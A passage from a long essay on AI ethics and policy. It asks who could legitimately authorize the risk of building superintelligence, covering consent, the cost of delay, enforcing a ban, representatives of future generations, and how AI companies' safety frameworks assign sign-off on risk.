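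An opponent of superintelligence could accept the first three premises and draw the opposite conclusion. If a risk to everyone needs authorization, and nothing could authorize it, then nobody may impose it. The impossibility of authorization alone doesn't favour either side, because the result depends on whether the default is freedom to proceed or a need for approval.

Missing consent does seem irrelevant in some cases. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict germ-line engineering, which changes genes that later generations inherit. People who do not yet exist can neither agree nor refuse, so parents who go ahead are not overriding anyone's refusal. People alive now, however, can refuse a risk from AI, and some already have.

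The objection also treats permission as all or nothing. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024), who criticize how their own field studies human extinction, say that decision procedures lie on a spectrum from less to more democratic, inclusive and diverse. A decision by a company's board is at the low end. A decision by an elected parliament after a public inquiry is further along, and agreement among many governments, each answerable to its voters, is further still. A developer that can't get the broadest form of permission might still be at fault for relying only on its board's approval.

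This reply is limited because one procedure can have more legitimacy than another and still not have enough. One country's parliament is surely a better judge of whether to risk everyone's lives than a company that expects to profit, but that doesn't mean the parliament may accept a 1% chance of extinction for the rest of the world. Degrees of legitimacy give developers a reason to seek more permission than they have, but the most they can get may still not be enough.

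### Technologies nobody voted on

Others accept that humanity could perhaps give permission but deny that anyone needs it. Aaronson's question about the printing press, cars and the Internet is an example. In late 2025, a reader commenting on thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* similarly asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever had both a scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support before people developed it.

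In the past, probably very few people asked permission before putting others at risk, but that doesn't by itself show that they were entitled to impose the risk. Factory owners once exposed their workers to poisons without telling them, and people don't now treat this as a precedent for doing the same.

The historical argument is stronger if it relies on implied consent. People went on to buy cars and phones, so perhaps they accepted the risks of new technology in general. Wong explains that this inference is difficult because implied consent to one risk has to come from people's behaviour in a sufficiently similar situation, so someone must find a technology with a comparable risk that people have already accepted. This requires an objective measure of risk, and it assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across contexts such as shopping and politics. It also gives a lot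 of power to the experts who make the comparison, since they can declare what the public has agreed to without asking the public.

None of the technologies in these lists seems comparable to superintelligence. Someone who disliked cellphones could decline to own one. When cars turned out to kill many people, governments could introduce speed limits and require seat belts, because humanity had survived to correct the problem. The first atomic test is the only striking precedent Häggström knows of for choosing to risk literally everything.

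The veto dilemma is also less serious if the veto covers only the largest risks. A veto over every factory and railway would stop progress, but a rule that required very broad approval only for projects with a real chance of killing everyone would have exempted nearly all past inventions. We can reasonably require more permission as the possible harm grows, much as a hospital asks for a signature before an operation but not before taking someone's temperature.

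Some people in the AI industry seem to have thought the public could refuse permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing there that the company needed to sell the public on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, or the public would get angry and not let the company build it. This is one person's memory of what unnamed colleagues said, so it is weak evidence of what the company believed, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that permission is irrelevant.

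### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom's argument about timing is a more serious challenge because, if it is right, people cannot avoid risk by refusing superintelligence. They would still be exposed to disease and ageing, and to other new technologies that a safe superintelligence might guard against.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

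(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends a great deal on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a threshold of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Even that is far higher than most people would think acceptable.

Besides building superintelligence now or never, humanity could wait while researchers make the systems safer. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population, if superintelligence would have prevented all of them. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. So, counting only people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If a year of work removes a tenth of the risk, waiting is clearly better when the risk starts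 at 20%, since it falls by two points, but waiting loses more lives than it saves when the risk starts at 5%, since it falls by only half a point.

Bostrom's fuller models give broadly similar results. The best choice is to launch quickly when the risk is low and to wait longer when it is high, though usually for less than ten years. An early launch is also favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. If the risk is extremely high and safety work does almost nothing to reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

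These calculations leave out people who might live in the future, and Bostrom says in his preface to an online version that an overall judgement would depend on other important factors too. Still, someone who calls for a ban should be willing to say how many deaths it might cause.

Even if every path is risky, it doesn't follow that permission is unnecessary. In Bostrom's own comparison with surgery, the patient decides, and the people who bear the risk have a strong claim to help choose. The choice also depends partly on how much risk a year of safety work removes. Nobody has a good estimate of this, and a company that profits from an early launch has an obvious reason to guess low.

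There may also be a moral difference between deaths caused by AI and deaths that occur during a delay. A developer whose system kills people has killed them, or at least played a large part in their deaths, whereas someone who dies of cancer during a delay is killed by the cancer. This distinction is less clear for a government that bans AI, since it would be stopping others from attempting a rescue. But it is usually acceptable to forbid a rescue that would put bystanders in serious danger. Traffic law, for example, forbids an ambulance driver from speeding through a crowded market, even when the passenger may die as a result.

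Another reply is that people can reverse a delay. A government that bans superintelligence this year can lift the ban next year, when it knows more. By contrast, Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects) rules out any recovery, so all the work of preventing it must come beforehand. This difference is a good reason to prefer delay when the evidence is balanced, but it holds only for humanity as a whole, since the delay is as final as extinction would be for the 62 million people who die in a given year.

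### The power needed to enforce a ban

A ban can only be temporary if the people who enforce it are willing to lift it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, raised a similar worry about the Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 call for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. According to thezvi, Ball thinks a country acting alone could not prevent superintelligence for long, so a ban would need a global organization with essentially unchecked power, and this would be worse than no ban. Nobody has authorized such an organization either. If AI companies lack the right to expose everyone to risk, an unelected world body might equally lack the right to stop them.

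Ball objected partly to the wording. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence permanently. He was concerned about a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was there to make the Statement more acceptable to people like Ball.

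The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. He is right, because a factory that employs children is hard to hide and a country can ban child labour without worrying much about what its rivals do. Tegmark's example shows that one can reasonably call for a rule before knowing how to enforce it, but not that an acceptable way of enforcing this one exists.

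Other critics questioned whether a ban needs a single powerful body. One pointed out that societies already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralizing power. thezvi also denies that the only options are an unchecked world organization and building superintelligence as soon as possible. Cremer and Kemp give an example from international law. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supplies, and in 1976 states agreed to a convention that prohibits hostile uses of weather modification. The convention seems to have curtailed further research, and it did not require a world government. States probably gave up much less by renouncing weather weapons than they would by renouncing superintelligence, so the example is encouraging but not very close.

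Cremer and Kemp take the danger of excessive power as seriously as Ball does. They warn that governments use frightening threats to justify emergency powers and then keep those powers. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which led the United States to build an enormous system of official secrecy and to give the president alone the ability to start a nuclear war. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This is a correlation, and governments may take more powers in disasters that are worse in ways the study did not measure.

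They propose giving ordinary citizens more control over which risks to take and how to prevent them. This answers part of Ball's objection. The organization he describes is frightening because nothing checks it. An agreement that national parliaments had to renew every few years would be much less frightening, but also easier to break. A ban weak enough to be harmless may fail to prevent superintelligence, and Ball is probably right that supporters of a ban have not yet said how they would manage this trade-off.

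### Whether voters would decide well

Even if humanity could give permission, it might decide badly. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would care a great deal about surviving, so they would have some reason not to insist on democracy until they knew whether it protected them best.

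Porter and Gibbons point to three weaknesses of voters and elections. Most voters know little about politics, because learning more takes effort and one vote hardly ever changes a result. For similar reasons, they have little incentive to correct their own biases. Politicians who want re-election also favour benefits that voters will notice soon. Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse shape, but a gambler who hasn't seen them has reason to doubt that this one will win. Porter and Gibbons recommend "political experimentalism", which would allow societies to try some liberal but non-democratic systems and compare the results.

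Cremer and Kemp reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think choosing which risks to take "must be a democratic endeavour", for three reasons. The future of the species is a shared project, so excluding anyone's views requires compelling arguments. Large and diverse groups often solve problems better than small groups of experts. And voters restrain extreme plans, since they are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that might kill them.

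Part of this disagreement is about Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns voters who choose independently between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. Porter and Gibbons think voters are probably right less than half the time on many important issues, including existential risk, and that real voters do not judge independently. Nobody has measured how often voters are right about extinction, so the theorem can't settle the dispute.

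Cremer and Kemp also argue from history that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to cause wars. Porter and Gibbons answer that liberal institutions such as courts and free markets, rather than elections, may be responsible. The famine record also calls for caution because a government that allows a famine has to face the survivors at the next election, but no government would face voters after an extinction. Elections could therefore help prevent extinction only if people foresaw the danger.

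The argument that voters neglect existential risks is weaker for AI than for existential risk in general. Porter and Gibbons say voters easily neglect most existential risks because they are distant, improbable and complicated. The risk from AI is certainly complicated, but many researchers think it could arrive within years, and electoral short-termism is less of a problem when the danger might come before the next election. A 1% chance of extinction is also enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion chance that Porter and Gibbons give for a catastrophic stellar explosion this century.

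Their argument also does not support the present arrangement, in which a handful of companies decide for the world. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know that another system would do better than democracy, or that the risk outweighs every other reason for democracy. Any alternative they would allow must still protect people's other basic rights, and any political inequality must benefit everyone. The present arrangement does not meet those conditions. It is also short-termist in its own way, because each company fears that a competitor will build advanced AI first.

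A project could be required to have both a finding by experts that it is safe and the approval of a large majority. Ignorant voters could not then start a dangerous project on their own, though they could still stop a safe one. Cremer and Kemp note that many people already complain that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If voters were equally cautious about a superintelligence that was safe, their mistake could, on Bostrom's assumptions, result in up to 62 million deaths a year.

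## Speaking for future generations

Launching superintelligence and banning it would both shape the lives of people not yet born, and nobody can ask them which they prefer. Even if Gunderson is right that consent is not the right test for them, a decision made today might wrong them in some other way, and someone alive might be entitled to decide for them.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

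The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the main difficulty, which he called the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies affect when people meet, move house and have children, so they also affect who is born. Parfit imagines a country that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. By the time things get worse, nobody alive would have existed if the country had conserved its resources. These people's lives are poor but still worth living, so it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off.

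Superintelligence would probably change people's lives more than any resource policy. A launch that went partly wrong might leave humanity permanently under the control of a few rulers. If life under them were still worth living, people born a century later could not say they would have been better off without the launch, because without it they would not exist. This argument helps a developer less than it seems to, because it also works against complaints about a ban. A woman who dies of cancer because governments banned superintelligence long before her birth would not have existed without the ban.

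Parfit still thought there were moral limits on how we may treat future people. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This lets us criticize the wasteful country without finding anyone it harmed, but it doesn't cover extinction, which changes how many people will live.

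To show how bad extinction would be, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild a civilization that might last for an extremely long time. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. If everyone dies, the people who would have lived in that civilization never exist, so none of them can complain of losing it.

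A person's consent normally removes their own objection. But if Parfit is right about extinction, there is a strong reason to avoid it that doesn't belong to any particular person. That reason would therefore be just as strong even if all eight billion people alive consented to the risk.

### Trustees who disagree

A common view is that living people act as trustees for future generations. Courts appoint guardians for infants, who cannot give instructions, and a guardian must act in the child's interests. Living people might authorize a risk for their descendants in the same way. However, a child can grow up and sue a guardian who wasted her inheritance. In the fiduciary theory that Rost describes, people must be able to dismiss their trustee, and the unborn can never do this.

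Living people also have a conflict of interest. The benefits that lead Bostrom to accept high risks, such as a cure for ageing, go to people alive at the launch, while most of the people whom extinction would deprive of life belong to later generations. A guardian who bet a child's inheritance and kept much of the winnings would be a bad guardian even if the odds were good.

Even trustees with no such conflict could disagree, because future people might gain from AI as well as lose by it. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 to 1, or 8 trillion future people. A trustee who counted them as well as the living would want developers to wait a year for almost any improvement in safety. Lowering the risk of extinction by less than a thousandth of a percentage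 point would be enough to justify the delay, compared with about 0.8 points if she counted only the living.

A second trustee might worry more about dangers that superintelligence could remove. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving the next thousand years is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. If a launch had a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise ended these threats, it would raise the chance of survival to 99%. This trustee would much rather launch than never launch. She would still wait if a year of safety work lowered the risk of the launch by more than about 0.1 points, but not for less. Both trustees care equally about future people, and they differ only about how dangerous the world is without superintelligence, which nobody knows. (The 0.1% is invented.)

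A third trustee might say he represents only people who will actually exist. He would care whether their lives go well, but wouldn't count extinction as a loss to them, because there would then be no future people to lose anything. So besides appointing someone to speak for the future, somebody has to decide which future people count and what the representative should assume about the facts.

### Experiments with an imaginary future generation

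In 2014 Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested whether a representative of the future changes what a group decides. They used a game in which each group of three students stood for one generation. A group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share it. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Whenever a group took A, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. If it took B, the options stayed the same. Choosing A therefore gave a group an extra 900 yen but left every later group with 900 yen less.

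In some groups, one member drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. The researchers call this member an imaginary future generation. This member still received a share of the group's money, and so had the same financial reason as the other members to prefer A.

The analysis covered 180 students in 60 groups. Of the 25 groups without a representative, 7 (28%) chose the sustainable option B, compared with 21 (60%) of the 35 groups with one. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, a later study, describes this as the first experiment to show that such representatives can make decisions fairer between generations.

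The representatives seem to have persuaded others as well as adding their own votes. Among the other members of their groups, 54% ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of the students in groups without a representative. The effect was clearest in groups where a questionnaire had found at least one member to be less generous towards others. But 10 of the 33 representatives with a recorded final opinion favoured A, siding with their own generation even though their only task was to speak for later ones.

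The experiment has some serious weaknesses. The students took instructions from university researchers and may have tried to do what they thought the researchers wanted. They could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, but nobody today can see the people who will live in 2150. The 60 groups were not fully independent, because they were arranged in only 12 chains, and each group could read its chain's earlier decisions on a whiteboard. The gap between 28% and 60% is large, but a repeat of the experiment could easily produce a much smaller one.

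Later work has mostly varied the method instead of repeating it exactly. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had people play alone in 36 versions of the choice. They found that players made more sustainable choices when they first took the position of the next generation and then returned to their own to decide. Much of this research comes from the group that invented the method. Kamijo and Saijo both co-wrote a further study, *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021), and most of their co-authors work at Kochi. More replications by people with no stake in the idea would be very useful.

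People also care whose descendants will benefit. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments with the same kind of game, one with 1,393 people in arbitrary groups and one with 1,781 people in which the groups were Japan and China. People chose the sustainable option more often if they believed future members of their own group would benefit, and the selfish option more often if they believed outsiders would. These results give reason to doubt that an American or Chinese trustee would act for future people everywhere.

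The hardest part of the decision about AI is knowing which option is better for future people. Everyone in the game already knows that B is better for later groups, so the representative only has to remind the others about those groups. With superintelligence, the two trustees above would each sincerely claim to be defending the better option. The experiments are good evidence that appointing someone to speak for the future can make a group less selfish, but they don't test whether it makes the group better at judging what future people need.

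Saijo calls the general approach "future design". In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) recalls a conversation in which he suggested that a society could pick a "Ministry of the Future" from its living members to negotiate with the rest. Someone told him that the Iroquois in North America had long considered decisions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come. His suggestion led to the first practical use of the method, in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where some residents discussed the town's plans as themselves and others spoke as people living there in 2060. Yahaba shows that ordinary people can do this outside a laboratory, but a town council can revise its plans a few years later, and a town plan doesn't endanger anyone outside the town.

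### Offices for the future

Several countries have created offices to speak for future generations, but the strongest of them did not last. From 2008 Hungary had a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who could investigate complaints about environmental damage, go to court, and seek the suspension of official decisions that threatened serious harm. In 2012 Hungary replaced the commissioner with a deputy ombudsman who has less independent power. Israel had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006, who could delay bills by demanding time to comment on them. John and MacAskill conclude from these cases that bodies with a veto or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. This is plausible, since a new government has little reason to keep an office that can block its plans, but two cases are limited evidence.

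Wales has the best-known surviving office for future generations. A 2015 law, the Well-being of Future Generations Act, requires Welsh public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, and a commissioner has monitored how well they do this since 2016. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), the commissioner can advise public bodies, carry out research, review how they apply the law, and make recommendations. He cannot give them orders. Of the 50 recommendations in his 2025 report, public bodies have so far adopted 22% and accepted another 30%. They have accepted many more "in principle", which commits them to little. Some of the changes are concrete. For example, all 13 of the local boards that coordinate public services are now assessing climate risks, up from about half before the report.

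But Derek Walker, the current commissioner, told the BBC that he was frustrated by the pace of progress (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the law after ten years, and the Senedd's *Fit for the Future* (2026) records complaints about the law's "lack of teeth". The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against public bodies. It also found that an accounting rule prevents him from saving money to pay for his own reviews, and it suggested that parliament, not the government, should appoint and fund him. A commissioner who depends on the government for his budget is poorly placed to resist it on important matters.

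Finland instead has a Committee for the Future made up of members of parliament. It studies long-term trends and new technologies and responds to the government's reports on the future, but it can't block a law or a project by itself. Its members are at least elected, so voters can remove them, though only present voters can do so. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales wants a similar committee there, and his *Future generations don't have a vote* cites Finland and Lithuania as models.

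### The United Nations Declaration

In September 2024, world leaders at a UN summit adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. According to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), it was the first agreement between governments to formally recognize the interests of people not yet born. The Secretary-General also proposed to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would argue for long-term thinking throughout the UN, and member states agreed to meet in 2028 to review their progress.

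Weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said the appointment would come "in the coming weeks". But in June 2025, the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and continuing reforms, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks this part of the Declaration. Governments' unwillingness to fund an official to speak for future people suggests that they gave up very little by recognizing those people's interests.

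Less visible work has continued. The UN planned a network of officials responsible for future generations across its agencies, and Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of countries that press for the Declaration to have some effect. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, partly in response to the Declaration. Tilbury, who has held a post in Gibraltar like the Welsh commissioner's, thinks routine arrangements of this kind may prove as important as an envoy. She may be right, but much of the European strategy concerns education, jobs and housing for people who are already alive. Young people have a good claim to more attention, but they can speak for themselves, and a policy that serves them well could still neglect people born in 2150.

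None of these offices could stop a dangerous project on its own authority. Hungary's commissioner came closest, but his powers covered environmental harm in one country. Even a fully funded UN envoy could only have advised and persuaded.

### The German climate decision

A court can sometimes do what these offices cannot. In 2021 Germany's highest court ruled on a climate law that required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, but did not specify enough about what should happen afterwards. The people who brought the case included German children and teenagers, as well as adults in Bangladesh and Nepal.

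The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) held that people not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect them, but nobody can enforce it as a right on their behalf. So the judges relied on the rights of people already alive. The constitution obliges the state to act on climate change, and to limit global warming, Germany can emit only so much more carbon dioxide. The more the law lets people emit before 2030, the more severely the state will have to restrict emissions afterwards. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, compares this to a driver who must brake harder the longer she waits to slow down. Because nearly everything people do causes some emissions, the judges concluded that generous limits today already have an "advance interference-like effect" on the later freedom of the young.

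The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how the country would reduce emissions after 2030. They pointed out that election cycles are short and that future generations have no say in politics, which is partly why the constitution limits what a present majority may do to the environment. They also held that when the science is uncertain, lawmakers must take account of sufficiently reliable signs that serious or irreversible harm is possible.

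This reasoning avoids the non-identity problem. A 15-year-old who brings a case in 2020 will be the same person in 2035, so she can argue that the law will leave her worse off. A young person could similarly argue that a government that allows an irreversible step in AI today removes choices she would otherwise have had as an adult.

But the argument would be harder to win for AI. The complainants succeeded on freedom but failed on life and health, which is the more natural claim to make about extinction. On that claim, the court would have intervened only if the state had done nothing, or if its measures were plainly unsuitable or fell well short of what was needed. In upholding the freedom claim, the court relied on a constitutional clause on protecting the natural foundations of life, and on a fairly direct link between present emissions and later restrictions. Experts disagree about whether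 the harm from AI will happen at all. The ruling also didn't help the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, because future German restrictions would not apply to them, and the judges found that even if Germany owed them protection, it had not failed in that duty.

### Guardians with more power

John and MacAskill propose reforms that would give the future more weight in politics. Independent research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends. Lawmakers would have to publish a "posterity impact statement" on any bill with significant effects beyond the next few years, much as builders assess the environmental effects of their projects. SOIF's *One year in practice* describes a similar Dutch policy check called the Generation Test. A permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and serving for about two years, would advise the government on behalf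 of future generations. John and MacAskill think governments could introduce all of these reforms now.

Their fourth proposal, which they call speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. No bill could become law without its approval. Its members would mostly be citizens chosen by lot, with some experts, and the size of their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later.

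Of the four, only the upper house could refuse permission for a dangerous project, and only if the project needed a new law. A company that could build superintelligence under existing law would not need the house's permission. The pensions would also work badly for this risk. If a project has a 99% chance of making the country richer and a 1% chance of killing everyone, a member who approves it will probably get a larger pension, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to punish her. The risk of her own death gives her a strong incentive to refuse, but no stronger than any other voter's.

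The main objection to such guardians is that they answer to nobody. Voters can remove a politician who misjudges what they want, but people in 2300 can't remove a guardian who misjudges what they will want, and that guardian can defend almost any policy by claiming to know their interests. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a critical review of the proposals, gives the example of overpopulation. In the twentieth century, experts who expected the world to run out of resources inspired mass sterilization and population control in India and China. Living people suffered terribly, and the predicted shortages did not arrive. The review does not suggest that John and MacAskill would approve of those programmes.

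Under John and MacAskill's plan, each house could block the other, and a constitution would protect the basic rights of people alive now. These safeguards would probably stop a new sterilization campaign, but they wouldn't establish whether the upper house is right about what the future needs. If the two houses blocked each other, whatever the law already allows would stay legal.

The objection has little force against an office that only gives advice, because an elected government still makes the decision and voters can punish it. It gets stronger as the office gains power. A guardian who could only delay a project, as Israel's commissioner could delay a bill, might be a reasonable compromise. Her mistakes could be harmful, but the government could overrule her once the delay ended. A guardian who could approve a risk of extinction on behalf of the unborn would be much harder to accept,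 since nobody could correct her if she was wrong.

### What these bodies have done about AI

So far they have done very little about AI, and nothing that would restrain a frontier developer. The Welsh commissioner has gone furthest, by making AI a focus area of his 2023 to 2030 strategy. According to the Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), the strategy is mainly about using AI well in services such as health care and education, protecting rights and fairness, and helping the nearly one in five people in Wales who lack basic digital skills. It treats AI as something for public bodies to adopt carefully.

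The Welsh Government's *AI plan for Wales integrated impact assessment* takes the 2015 law to mean that every decision on developing and adopting AI must consider more than its immediate benefits. That standard could matter a great deal if the American and Chinese governments applied it to their own companies. But the Welsh law applies only to public bodies in Wales, none of which is training a frontier model. Even if the commissioner gains the power to go to court, he will not be able to use it against the companies training those models.

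## What AI companies say about their right to decide

In the United States, companies don't need approval from any public body to train a frontier model, so they decide themselves whether to train one. Their leaders seldom claim a right to make this decision. They more often say that the public should have a say in it, but the companies' written procedures don't include a way for the public to take part.

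### Altman's board and Amodei's answer

In 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI hoped to let "wide swaths of the world" choose representatives for a board that would help govern it. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why "these fuckers get to decide what happens to me".

Ten years later, no such board exists. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres recalls the remark and notes that OpenAI's directors include a former chief technology officer of Facebook, a retired US Army general and Altman himself. Torres accuses Altman of lying, though Altman may have meant the plan seriously and later dropped it. Altman's remark described the complaint of people outside OpenAI well, but the company has done little to answer it beyond funding some public consultations that had no power over what it builds.

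More recently, in an interview about the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, reported by Fortune (2025), Altman said that he and OpenAI's board make the final decisions and that "the person you should hold accountable is me". Most people seem to have no way to do that. The board can dismiss him, and did so in November 2023, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. People outside the company have even less power over him than the board does.

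In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he had also told Cooper he was uneasy about a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he wanted regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* adds that he called the work "an experiment", on which Anthropic was trying to put guardrails.

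Amodei's answer concedes less than it seems to. The head of a drug company is also unelected, but the company cannot sell a new drug without approval from a regulator that answers to an elected government. No elected official had to approve Amodei's decisions, and CBS News observed at the time that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers even to test their models for safety.

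In October 2026 Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes clear that Altman was talking about hacks, scams and other misuse. He made an exception for the gravest dangers, such as people losing control of AI, so it would be unfair to quote him as asking people to accept extinction. Cars and the Internet cause harms comparable to the misuse he described, and people put up with them. His view is a reasonable one to put to voters, but nobody has done so yet.

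The exception he made raises the harder question of who decides how small the risk of extinction from AI must become before the work may continue. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then headed Google DeepMind, all signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. If there is some risk, and the world should not accept it, somebody has to set that limit, and at present the companies do so through their safety frameworks.

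### Who signs off on the risk

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities to look for in its models and what to do if it finds them. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff must write a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. Anthropic says it aims to weigh these "from the perspective of the world at large". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They don't have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, until after they decide.

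The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other companies' models already create, being small. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because nearly any company could make the same argument. Suppose five companies together create a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the risk would fall only to 9% if any one of them stopped. Each can truthfully say that it adds one percentage point, but that leaves five of the ten points for which no company takes responsibility.

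Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, need safeguards before release. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, also need them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and leadership decides what is sufficient. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils make this judgement.

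All three companies leave themselves room to respond to less careful rivals. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
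| Who sets the thresholds | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and scaling officer | The company | The company |
| Who signs off | Chief executive and scaling officer | Senior leadership | Internal councils |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board | Nobody outside Google |
| If rivals go ahead without safeguards | No firm duty to pause | May relax its requirements | May not adopt some protections |

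This table includes no government or other public body, though outsiders can comment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report using a great deal of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. The scrutiny was still serious, but METR had no power to stop a model.

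The threshold is hard for outsiders to apply, so the public has to rely on Anthropic to say whether it has been reached. It concerns AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic considers it met if, among other conditions, progress is running at double its earlier rate or the company expects it to. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and admits that it has been hard to put into practice. On 9 November, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors that the company had met it because of "what we expect from future models", as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

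OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also chose the safeguards for its release. By then, it was already rewriting the framework that contained the threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes this.

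OpenAI may have judged Astra correctly. But a drug company that wrote its own approval standard, graded its own trial and could change the standard midway would not have the public's permission to sell the drug, however good its scientists were.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

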